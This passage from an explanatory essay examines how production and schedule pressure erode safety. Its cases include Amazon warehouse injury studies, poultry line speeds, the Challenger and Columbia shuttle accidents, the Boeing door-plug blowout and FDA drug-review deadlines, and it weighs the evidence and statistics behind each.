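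Project Soteria was large but not a controlled experiment. The pandemic changed staffing, orders and working conditions at the same time, and statistical adjustment can remove such influences only if the model represents them correctly. The finding about warnings is especially hard to interpret. The team suggested that stress and the fear of dismissal made people more likely to get hurt, but a worker slowed by a sore shoulder is also more likely to receive a warning and, later, to report an injury. Some of the team's recommendations also conflict. It calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, but only if Amazon also increased staffing, gave people far more unpaid time off and issued many more warnings, which the same analysis had linked to a higher risk of injury.

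Amazon could have helped settle the question with a trial that paused warnings at some randomly chosen warehouses and continued them at others. The project team appears to have suggested trying new time-off rules at a few sites, but according to a later document, managers turned this down.

The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* describes a second internal study, Project Elderwand. In 2021 it estimated that people taking items off shelves could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds, before their risk of a back injury rose. The Senate committee concluded that Amazon had declined to impose this limit because of its possible effect on customers. Amazon says it tested whether forced breaks would slow the work and reduce muscle and joint disorders, and found that they did not help. Even if the breaks failed,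 that would not show that 1,940 was the wrong limit.

Amazon rejects the report's main conclusion. It says that Soteria was a flawed analysis it never used, and that its own expert economists found the methods inaccurate. It also points to a case in Washington state, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling addressed whether the regulator had proved its case, which is a narrower question than whether faster work leads to more injuries, but it is still a reason not to treat the committee's account as settled.

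Amazon reports that its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries became faster. But it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting the number of steps, not to pushing people harder. If so, the trend does not show what happens to injuries when people work faster. The Senate committee's staff also objected to the choice of 2019 as the starting year, calling it an "outlier year", according to Axios' *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024).

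The two sides also disagree about how Amazon compares with other companies. The committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as other companies' warehouse workers. Both figures can be right, because the industry average includes Amazon, which makes up a large part of it. If Amazon did half of all warehouse work and had exactly twice everyone else's injury rate, its rate would be 33% above the average. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with other employers of more than 1,000 people, and its smaller buildings with courier companies. In the courier comparison, its 2023 rate was 6.3, against an average of 9.7. Companies also differ in their products, machinery and record-keeping, so none of these comparisons can isolate the effect of work rates.

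Fortune (2024) reported that almost half of Amazon's warehouse workers were injured during the week of Prime Day, the company's annual sale, in 2019, but this may misread an annual rate. The underlying figure was nearly 45 injuries per 100 workers. Injury rates are usually annual, and if this one was too, about 45 workers in 100 would be injured over a full year of such weeks, and fewer than one in 100 during the week itself.

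### Truck drivers paid by the mile

Many long-distance truck drivers in the United States earn a set amount per mile and little or nothing while waiting to load. A driver who loses three hours at a warehouse can recover the lost pay only by driving faster or for longer. The driver is in a similar position to the mechanic in the multitask example, but is also risking their own life.

The economist Michael Belzer and his colleagues studied drivers at J.B. Hunt, a large American trucking company, and found that better-paid drivers had fewer crashes. This conflicts with the simple multitask model, in which a higher piece rate should encourage people to hurry. It may be that drivers who need a certain income can earn it in fewer miles when each mile pays more. Better pay may also attract and keep experienced drivers. The research compared higher and lower pay, so it cannot show whether paying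 drivers by the hour would reduce crashes.

### Line speed in poultry and pork plants

The moving line in a meat plant sets the pace of work, and critics have long argued that faster lines injure workers. In January 2025 the US Department of Agriculture published two studies of this question in poultry and pork plants, some of which had permission to run faster than the usual limit. In the poultry study, the number of pieces each worker handled per minute predicted the worker's risk of muscle and joint disorders, but the speed of the evisceration line, where the birds' organs are removed, did not by itself. The researchers called the number of pieces per minute the "piece rate", although it had nothing to do with pay.

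Line speed and the number of birds each worker handles can change by different amounts because a plant can add staff when it speeds up. Suppose 20 people work on a line that carries 140 birds a minute, so that each handles seven. If the plant raises the speed to 175 and employs 25 people, each still handles seven, but if it keeps 20, each handles 8.75, or 25% more.

Workers on slower lines were also at risk. The researchers judged 81% of the poultry workers and 46% of the pork workers they assessed to be at high risk of these disorders. Any further harm from speed is harder to detect when most workers are already at high risk. The studies also assessed risk mainly from the physical demands of each job rather than by counting injuries over several years.

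In March 2025, as the department moved to let more plants run faster, it said there was no direct link between processing speed and injuries. Its own studies support the narrower conclusion that a faster line need not raise a worker's risk if the plant adds enough people to keep each person's workload the same. A rule that limits only line speed leaves that staffing decision to the plant.

### Injuries that never reach the record

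The same pressure that causes injuries can stop people from reporting them. Filling in a report takes time away from output, and a worker who fears dismissal may not want to draw attention to a sore back. Managers with a target for reducing injuries also face a form of the multitask problem, because they can meet the target either by preventing injuries or by recording fewer of them, and recording fewer may be easier.

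Suppose workers at a warehouse have ten injuries a year and report eight of them. After managers raise the quota, injuries increase by 40% to 14, but workers report only half of them, or seven. An inspector who relied on the reports would see a small improvement.

Tahira Probst and Maja Graso studied production pressure and accident reporting in a 2013 survey of American copper miners, *Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* They asked miners about accidents they had reported to the company and accidents they had not. Miners who felt more production pressure described more accidents and had more negative attitudes towards reporting them.

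The survey cannot establish that the pressure caused the accidents, because the same miners reported both, and those who had been hurt may remember their managers as more demanding. Managers may also push hardest in dangerous jobs. Even so, a link between pressure and reluctance to report is enough to make company records an unreliable measure of the effects of pressure.

Reporting errors can also bias results in the opposite direction. Miners may feel safer reporting an injury when metal prices are high and the company needs workers, and say nothing when prices are low and they fear for their jobs. Recorded injuries could then rise during a boom because miners report more of them. Charles and colleagues tested this by separately examining injuries that are hard to hide, such as those from a sudden accident and those that killed, disabled or kept someone off work. These also increased with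 prices, so changes in reporting probably do not explain the whole result.

A similar doubt applies to Project Soteria's results on time off. The team measured reported injuries, and a worker who can take three days off without explanation may never report a strained wrist. Time off would then lower the recorded rate even if it prevented no injuries, although it might also help the wrist heal.

The Senate HELP Committee accuses Amazon of keeping injuries out of official records. American employers must record an injury if it needs more than first aid. The committee alleges that staff at Amazon's on-site clinics often treated injured workers themselves and delayed sending them to outside doctors, which lowered the number of recordable cases. Amazon denies this and says the federal safety regulator investigated its record-keeping and found only small clerical errors. The committee relied partly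 on interviews with 135 current and former workers who had come forward, so it is unclear how common the practice was.

Comparing minor and serious injuries can help show whether reporting has changed. Workers can easily leave a bruise unreported but not an amputation, so a fall in minor injuries alone would suggest that they had stopped reporting them. Amazon's rate of injuries causing at least one day off work instead fell by 75% between 2019 and 2023, much more than the 28% fall in all recordable injuries. This pattern is hard to explain by workers hiding minor injuries. It could reflect safer work, but a company can also reduce lost days by giving injured people lighter duties or bringing them back sooner, and the committee alleges that Amazon made some workers return too early.

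## How schedule pressure wears down safety margins in organisations

A company can meet its delivery dates for years while its safety margin shrinks. The safety margin is the distance between how people run the work and the point where it fails. Injury records may not show the shrinkage, because a smaller margin does no harm until somebody needs it. Jens Rasmussen, James Reason and Diane Vaughan therefore looked for the origins of major accidents in the ordinary decisions people made over the preceding years.

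### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, modelled how safe practice erodes. His model would place three limits on the work in an airline's maintenance base. If the base costs too much, the airline fails. If the workload is too heavy, staff cannot or will not carry it. If the work becomes too careless, an aircraft crashes. Staff can do the job in many ways within those limits, because no procedure settles every detail.

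Managers cut time and cost to avoid economic failure, and mechanics find easier methods to avoid overload. Both bring the work closer to a third limit, beyond which it is no longer safe, although nobody intends this. People also vary their methods from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of molecules in a gas. If the variations that save time or effort are the ones that last, normal practice gradually moves closer to an accident.

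People notice when they approach the limits of their budget or workload, because budgets go into the red and staff get exhausted. They can't see how close they are to the limit of safe operation, partly because hazardous work usually has several layers of protection. Suppose a fault has to pass three independent checks, each of which misses one fault in ten. One fault in 1,000 gets through. A crew that drops its check may think it has raised that to one in 100, but if another crew has also dropped its check without telling anyone, the true figure is one in ten. Neither crew notices a difference day to day, since most jobs have no fault to catch.

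Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. His diagram of the accident includes extra equipment fitted by the shipyard, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's working patterns. The people responsible worked in separate departments and companies, and each was trying to do a normal job and keep costs down. He concludes that if a safety measure had prevented the final error, another error would very likely have caused the accident later.

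The model also predicts that safety campaigns work only while they continue, because the pressure to reduce cost and effort never stops. Rasmussen expects people to use up much of any extra safety margin engineers add, citing radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He prefers making the limit of safe operation visible and letting people practise working near it.

### Reason on production and protection, Vaughan on what becomes normal

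In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason describes a company that has to divide its money and time between production and protection. As in the multitask model, output is easier to measure. When protection works, managers see no accidents, but they would also see none if they had been lucky. Managers who are short of money therefore find it easier to justify spending on output. Reason adds that companies often use better protection to increase production. The Davy lamp, which was less likely to ignite gas, let mine owners work seams that had been too dangerous before, and explosions increased.

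In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Vaughan described how people at NASA gradually came to treat anomalies as normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, summarises her account of a culture shaped by demands for efficiency, production pressure, deference to hierarchy and even rule-following. Vaughan argued that managers did not knowingly gamble with lives, but took each anomaly through the official process, found grounds for accepting it, and then used it as the standard for judging the next one.

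All three explanations involve gradual change under pressure, but they differ about what changes. Rasmussen argues that people making sensible local savings separately can together cause an accident, even if nobody's beliefs about safety change. Reason argues that managers underspend on protection because they have poor evidence of what it achieves. Vaughan argues that the standard itself changes, so people can be sincerely following it when the accident happens. An auditor comparing work with written rules might catch a crew that skips a check, but would pass a company that had changed the rule.

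### What fifty successes prove

Suppose a shortcut has a 1-in-200 chance of causing a disaster each time. The chance that it goes well 50 times running is:

- (1 − 1/200)⁵⁰ = 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78, or 78%

If 20 crews each took the shortcut 50 times, about 16 would finish with a perfect record. Each of those crews would also have saved nearly 17 hours, at 20 minutes a time. They would know from experience that the shortcut saves time, and they might think their experience also showed it was safe.

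A crew that has used a shortcut successfully 50 times has learned very little about its safety. Suppose the crew initially thought the risk of failure on each use was equally likely to be 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000. Fifty successes in a row would happen 78% of the time at the higher risk and 99.8% of the time at the lower, so the crew should still see a 44% chance that the higher risk is the true one. It would need about 600 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 200.

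Near misses can warn of danger before an accident, if people do not count them as successes. Before each of two space shuttle accidents, NASA had seen damage for years to the part that eventually failed.

### Challenger and the plan for 24 flights a year

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings that worked poorly in the cold.

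NASA had planned to fly the shuttle more and more often. According to the June 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, an early plan was for a mission a week, and in 1985 the agency still expected to reach 24 missions a year by 1990. It had not provided the resources for this, and the nine flights of 1985 were already straining the system.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers reversed it although their engineers still objected. The officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the continuing objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety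 representative to the teleconference between Marshall and Thiokol.

The commission called the launch decision flawed and a contributing cause of the accident, but it connected the schedule to that decision only loosely, saying that the need to fly often and on time may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns. It thought Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer, and it found no outside pressure on NASA to launch that day.

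The evidence that schedule pressure played a part is stronger for the years before the Challenger accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's finding that Thiokol and NASA managers had come to accept the seal problems as "unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, argued that engineers could not always work fast enough to meet the original safety criteria and keep to a reasonable launch schedule, so people subtly altered the criteria. He put the resulting chance of failure at around 1% per flight. At that rate, a run of 24 successful flights, like the one before Challenger's last, would happen by luck 79% of the time.

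### Columbia and 19 February 2004

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives an unusually detailed account of the schedule at the time.

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and the agency feared losing support from the White House and Congress. Planners considered the date realistic when they set it in 2001. By the late summer of 2002, earlier flights had slipped but NASA had kept the date, so it needed ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the day. Staff cut back tests, planned to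 work through holidays and prepared to add a third shift. In December 2002 programme managers thought Node 2 would most probably launch in March or April 2004, but their target was still 19 February.

The decision most closely linked to the schedule came after a large piece of foam broke off Atlantis's tank in October 2002. It came from the left bipod ramp, as did the foam that later hit Columbia. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which staff would have had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. Managers instead assigned an "action", a weaker category that NASA had never used for a known loss of foam from that area. The report on this action was not due until after the next flight, and it was then postponed until after Columbia's.

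Managers also had to launch the next flight by early December to bring a space station crew home before it exceeded a 180-day limit in orbit. The limit was meant to protect the crew, but it gave managers another reason to hurry, as duty-hour limits had for the pilots at Tenerife.

At the review for that next flight, managers accepted a weak case for flying. One slide included the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off that area, but the board later found that it had come off on about 10% of flights. Another argument in the slides was that foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights. If bipod foam came off on 10% of those flights, only about 11 of them provided evidence of how dangerous such a loss was. Even if one loss in ten destroyed the shuttle, there would be a 31% chance of 11 safe returns in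 a row.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed the schedule more firmly in some parts of its report than in others. It wrote that the high-pressure environment "unquestionably affected Columbia", but its formal finding was that the countdown to Node 2 "may have begun to influence managers' decisions", including the one about Atlantis's foam. The more cautious finding fits the evidence better, because NASA had been accepting foam damage for two decades and had called it an "accepted flight risk" in 1992, nine years before anyone chose the Node 2 date.

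NASA also grounded the whole shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002 after finding technical problems on Discovery, including cracks, although this used up much of the time left in the schedule. Schedule pressure therefore did not make managers ignore every warning. On Vaughan's account, they may have treated the cracks differently from foam because the cracks were a new problem and foam had become a familiar one. The board's report agrees with her theory, but this is not independent support because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she largely wrote one of the report's chapters.

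Managers may not have felt the pressure they were passing on. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, chairman of the Columbia accident board, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. Workers told the board that NASA praised people for finding spare days and that nobody wanted to be the one to admit a date was impossible.

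### Boeing and the missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and eight people had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. The aircraft had made about 150 flights without them.

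Boeing had been raising 737 production towards 38 aircraft a month and planned to reach about 50. This fuselage arrived at the factory in Renton, Washington, with faulty rivets beside the plug. The company often repaired such defects while the aircraft kept moving down the assembly line, so jobs could be done out of order. Workers opened the plug to reach the rivets, but nobody recorded its removal as required, which would have prompted an inspection afterwards. Somebody then closed the plug without the bolts. The only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team who had opened a plug before was on holiday.

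Some factory workers told the NTSB that they were under pressure to work too fast. But in its 2025 report, the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that workers needed to follow the removal process consistently, with no mention of the schedule. It also said that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had failed to make Boeing correct repeated lapses in that process. A slower line might have helped, but a worker who did not know that opening a plug required a record could have failed to make one at any speed.

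The FAA's later enforcement case has a clearer link to delivery dates. In September 2025 the agency proposed $3.1 million in fines and alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The colleague, who had authority to certify aircraft, had judged that the plane did not meet the standards. This allegation does not concern the missing bolts.

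In June 2018, while Boeing was raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at its Renton factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that workers were exhausted and urged a halt to production. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed over the next nine months, killing 346 people. Investigators concentrated on the design of a flight control system, and Pierson has argued that they paid too little attention to the factory. His warning is good evidence that the factory was under pressure in 2018, but it does not show that this pressure caused either crash.

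### How the pressure reaches the operating room

The people who set schedules are usually far from those who do the dangerous work. *Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) uses Reason's terms to describe this separation. Anaesthetists, pilots and plant operators work at the "sharp end" of a system, while managers, designers and regulators at the "blunt end" control the time, staff and rules that people at the sharp end have to work with.

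In one reported case, an anaesthetist working a weekend had a team of four, including herself, to cover five urgent operations in two buildings. The surgeons complained about delays, and a nurse insisted that her own case go first. For about an hour, the anaesthetist and her whole team were busy with these operations. Nobody would have been free if a serious accident victim had arrived, though the team was supposed to be able to start such an operation within ten minutes. No victim arrived, all the patients had their operations, and many at the hospital regarded the situation as typical.

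Accident victims who needed immediate surgery arrived once or twice a week. If they came evenly through the week, the chance of one arriving in any given hour would be about 1%. Betting that the reserve team would not be needed in that hour would nearly always succeed, and the hospital could easily come to treat the team as spare capacity. But using the team for other operations may also have been the right choice, because most accident victims came later in the evening and finishing those operations early would free staff for them.

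Cook and Woods list several aims that the anaesthetist could not meet with any single choice: protecting the patient, cutting costs, avoiding lawsuits, keeping good relations with surgeons and holding staff in reserve. If a patient shows a slight sign of heart disease, another test may protect that patient but delay everyone else and annoy the surgeon, and it will often find nothing. Employers can make such choices harder by holding people responsible for results without giving them enough authority. After the Three Mile Island accident, managers at one nuclear plant insisted that staff follow written procedures word for word. Workers did "what the boss wanted, not what he said" to cope with the gaps and contradictions in those procedures.

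In a survey of 647 anaesthetists in California, 47% replied. Of those, 49% had seen production pressure lead a colleague to do something they considered unsafe, such as going ahead with a planned operation on a patient nobody had properly assessed. Respondents described open pressure from surgeons to hurry and to proceed instead of cancelling, as well as pressure they put on themselves to get along with surgeons and avoid delays.

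The true share would be 23% if none of the anaesthetists who didn't reply had seen such a case, and 76% if all of them had. Even the lower figure suggests a common problem, but it is a count of witnesses rather than unsafe operations. A person could answer yes after seeing one event in a long career, and several people may have seen the same one.

Trainees in a later national survey reported even more. Healzer, Howard and Gaba (1997), in *APSF-Sponsored Research Probes Resident Attitudes about Patient Safety*, found that 94% had at least once seen a patient anaesthetised for a planned operation without sufficient evaluation. Thirty-seven percent had seen someone fail to call for help in a major crisis to avoid looking bad. Only about 15% of trainees replied, and those who had seen something alarming may have been more likely to reply. Healzer and colleagues describe the effect on patients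 as unclear.

### Hindsight, untested theories and schedules that people met safely

If an accident victim had died waiting that weekend, an inquiry that knew the outcome would probably have condemned the anaesthetist for leaving no reserve. Cook and Woods argue that critics who say safety should always come first ignore the choices people face, since the safest option would always be to give no anaesthetic. Rasmussen similarly argues that people almost never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident an investigator can always find somebody who broke one.

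Hindsight can also affect which explanation becomes established. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says that most journalists and academics relied on the Challenger commission's evidence and mainly added support for its view that bad communication was to blame. Many later books may therefore repeat a single interpretation. *Power to Explore* may be biased in Marshall's favour, but readers can easily check its criticism against the later books' sources.

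Evidence written down before the outcome is less open to hindsight bias. Examples include Thiokol's advice, NASA's slides from December 2002, Pierson's warning, and observations published by SpaceRef from some reviewers of NASA's preparations to fly again after Columbia. The reviewers acknowledged that they had hindsight on earlier decisions, but they wrote before the next launch that many fundamental concerns about the organisation persisted. On that flight, a large piece of foam came off the tank and narrowly missed Discovery's wing, according to *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. Similar warnings may also have come before uneventful flights.

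Rasmussen's model is particularly hard to test because it counts any company that has an accident as having crossed the boundary, while a company without one may not have reached it yet. Rasmussen supported his claim about drift with reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and those reports leave out the companies that stayed safe.

Computer simulations provide only limited evidence of this drift. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift Rasmussen described, which shows that his assumptions are consistent with his conclusion but not that real organisations behave that way. Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, simulated a general organisation using relationships from earlier research. In their model, production pressure could stop people learning from incidents, however well they communicated, because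 safety tasks take time. Researchers could test these ideas by tracking, for example, the share of required checks that crews complete at many plants over several years. If drift is occurring, this share should fall faster where schedules are tighter, and plants where it falls further should later have more accidents.

Some organisations appear to combine a fast pace with few accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought accidents might be unavoidable in some complex industries with little slack. Lyneis and Madnick contrast his view with the work of Karlene Roberts and others, who studied "high reliability organisations" such as aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land planes in quick succession on a crowded deck. Roberts credited these organisations' reliability to their culture, design, constant training and backup for people and equipment. All of these cost money, so the carriers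 do not show that a company under pressure to cut costs could do the same.

President Kennedy set NASA's Apollo programme a deadline of landing a person on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA launched no crew for 21 months while it redesigned the spacecraft, and it still reached the Moon with five months to spare. The schedule had room for a long safety delay, although eleven crewed Apollo flights are too few to show that the risk was low. By contrast, the schedule for Node 2, a module of the International Space Station, had no spare time left by December 2002.

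## When safety reviewers work to a deadline: evidence from drug approval

NASA's managers had to weigh safety against their launch schedule. Reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, have the sole job of judging whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, but since 1992 they too have had target dates. The FDA has approved hundreds of drugs under these rules and recorded each approval date, so researchers can compare many decisions instead of working back from a single disaster.

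### The review clock

An application for a new drug can run to more than 100,000 pages, according to Cohen, Gurun and Li's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020). Reviewers decide whether to approve the drug, and they also settle the dose, the diseases it may treat and the warnings on its label. A hurried review can therefore do harm even when the drug deserves approval, for example by leaving out a warning about a dangerous interaction with another medicine.

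Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees, which it has used to hire more staff. The FDA aims to finish 90% of its reviews by a deadline. The deadline is six months for "priority" drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatment. For standard drugs, it was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012) that the FDA risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. Once a review misses its deadline, it can no longer count towards the year's target, so staff have less reason to hurry.

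Pressure should therefore be greatest just before the target date. If this pressure leads to worse decisions, the drugs the FDA approves in those last weeks should go on to cause more problems than those it approves earlier or after the date.

The law clearly affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008 and estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a pending drug in each month of its review. After 1992, approvals of priority drugs bunched in month six. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in month 12 under the first deadline and in month 10 under the second. The shift from 12 to 10 is strong evidence that the deadline caused the bunching, because there is no reason the drugs would have become ready for approval two months sooner.

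The size of the peak is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues report that approval of a priority drug was eight times as likely in month six as in month four. But for each month, their figure for the period before the law is the reciprocal of their figure for the period after it (0.057 and 17.5 for month six), so the figures seem to measure the change between the two periods, not the height of the peak.

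### The 2008 study and the FDA's reply

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first linked this bunching to safety in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the last two months before the target date, called deadline drugs here, with all the others. They looked for serious safety problems, such as a withdrawal from the market or a new boxed warning (the strongest warning on an American drug label), and found them in 14% of the 97 deadline drugs and 3% of the 216 others.

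The FDA objected at once. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, it said its own database of approval times differed from Carpenter's. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, rejected the idea that deadlines affected safety and said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready.

Clark Nardinelli and two FDA colleagues then replied in the same journal, and the FDA published its counts. It classed 88 drugs as deadline approvals and 226 as others. It had withdrawn 5.7% of the deadline drugs for safety reasons, compared with 2.7% of the others, and had added boxed warnings to 11.4% of the deadline drugs, compared with 8.4% of the others. Both differences were in the same direction as Carpenter's, but neither was statistically significant (P = 0.19 for withdrawals and P = 0.395 for boxed warnings).

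Carpenter corrected his data and stood by his conclusion. In KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admits leaving out four or five boxed warnings but says the FDA had missed many too. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives his new rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others.

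The FDA counted withdrawals and warnings separately, so its figures are hard to compare with Carpenter's. But it named every drug, and four appear on both lists. Counting those four once gives 13 deadline drugs and 23 others with a serious problem.

| | Deadline drugs with a problem | Other drugs with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% of 97 | 3% of 216 |
| Carpenter's correction | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
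| FDA's two lists combined | 15% of 88 | 10% of 226 |

The two sides therefore agreed about the deadline drugs but disagreed about the comparison group. Carpenter's 5% implies about 11 problem drugs in that group, less than half the FDA's 23. If deadlines made no difference, a gap between the two groups as large as the FDA's would still occur about one time in four, but one as large as Carpenter's would occur less than one time in 100.

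Eight of the FDA's 23 are psychiatric medicines, such as Zyprexa and Cymbalta. The FDA was adding boxed warnings to whole families of antidepressants and antipsychotics in those years, so such a warning is weak evidence of how carefully reviewers had examined a particular drug. Without those eight, the rate for the other drugs would be 6.6%, close to Carpenter's figure. The deadline group also has doubtful cases. It counts two forms of the antibiotic Trovan as separate drugs, and it includes Avandia and Actos, two related diabetes drugs that received boxed warnings on the same day. Counting each pair once would cut its total from 13 to 11.

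The dispute did not overturn the finding that approvals were bunched. Deadline drugs also still had a higher rate of problems than other drugs, but the difference was smaller than first reported. Their rate was nearly five times as high in the original study, three times as high in Carpenter's correction, and about one and a half times as high in the FDA's lists, where the difference could be due to chance.

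### What reviewers may leave out at the end

In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues analysed 337 drugs that the FDA had approved between 1993 and 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, priority status and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease. Drugs approved just before their review deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Safety alerts were also more common for drugs approved just before the deadline.

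These estimates are imprecise. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* advises particular caution about withdrawals because they are rare and can depend on things other than a drug's safety.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage occurs late in the review, when staff write the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications and that they rushed to finish labels at the end. Among drugs that the FDA approved between 1986 and 2006, Carpenter and colleagues found that those reviewed under a deadline were less likely than those reviewed without one to go before an advisory committee of outside experts. Across all these drugs, those approved in the last two months before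 a deadline also seemed less likely to have gone before a committee, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

This explanation is plausible, because consulting a committee takes time and a hurried reviewer can skip it. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether it accounts for the safety problems. The FDA tends to consult its committees about difficult applications, so some drugs may have had no meeting because they didn't need one.

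The incentives also resemble the multitask problem. When the FDA misses a deadline, everyone can see it immediately and the agency may lose money, whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear.

### Later studies of the deadline

FDA officials returned to the question with longer follow-up in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). Of the 219 drugs they examined, 11 were withdrawn for safety reasons and 30 received a new boxed warning by July 2016. How close to the target date the FDA had approved a drug did not predict either outcome, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulation.

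They concluded that reviewers might not be able to prevent such problems with the data they have. That is reasonable for rare side effects. If a drug causes liver failure in one user in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has an 82% chance of seeing no case at all, and if there is no case to find, an extra month of review would not help. More time could still help a reviewer notice a hint of a problem already in the data or write a clearer label.

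The null result does not rule out a moderate effect, because it rests on only 41 withdrawals and warnings. The study also left out drugs that companies submitted before 21 November 1997. This excluded three of the five withdrawn deadline drugs on the FDA's earlier list (Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar), which date from 1996. Deadlines may have done more harm in the first years of the law, or those three withdrawals may have been due to chance. Two of the researchers, including Nardinelli, had already taken part in the dispute by signing the FDA's 2008 reply.

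Another study supports Carpenter's side. It covered drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and used a wider definition of a safety event. HealthDay reports that these events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near their deadline. According to the BMJ, 52 drugs were approved within 60 days of their deadline, and there were 123 events, three times as many as in the FDA officials' study. Having more events allowed the researchers to detect smaller differences, but some of the events were less serious than a withdrawal.

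In the same study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had 0.46 times as many safety events as drugs with longer reviews. A priority drug approved in the last weeks before its six-month deadline belongs to both the short-review and near-deadline groups. If the two effects multiply, as models of this kind usually assume, it would have 1.9 × 0.46 = 0.87 times as many events as a drug with a long review that ended well away from its deadline. A short review is therefore not obviously more dangerous than a long one. However, the FDA may finish quickly when the evidence is clear, so the result does not show that it could safely shorten every review.

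### December, month-ends and holidays

Reviewers also appear to hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen and colleagues examined American approvals since 1980 and found that the FDA made 15% of them in December, almost twice the average for other months. In a second sample covering the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea, the share was 21%, nearly three times the average. The American figure is more reliable because its dates come from the FDA, while the other dates come from a commercial database that records when a drug was first registered or launched.

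Approvals also rose at the end of each month. In the week before Thanksgiving they rose only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year they rose in Asia but not in America or Europe.

Cohen and colleagues know of no regulator that must approve a certain number of drugs by 31 December. The FDA reports its output for a year that ends in September, so a push to improve those figures would produce a surge in September rather than December. The researchers think reviewers want to finish pending work before a natural break. Similarly, the pilots in NASA's incident reports more often hurried because of their own predisposition than because a supervisor told them to.

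To see whether these drugs were less safe, Cohen and colleagues counted how often doctors, patients and manufacturers reported harm. They compared drugs approved in the same year for the same disease. The table shows their estimates converted to percentages.

| When the drug was approved | Reports in the US | Reports in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| December | 23% more | 18% more |
| Last 8 to 11 days of a month | 24% more | 8% more |
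| Week before Thanksgiving | 144% more | 27% fewer |

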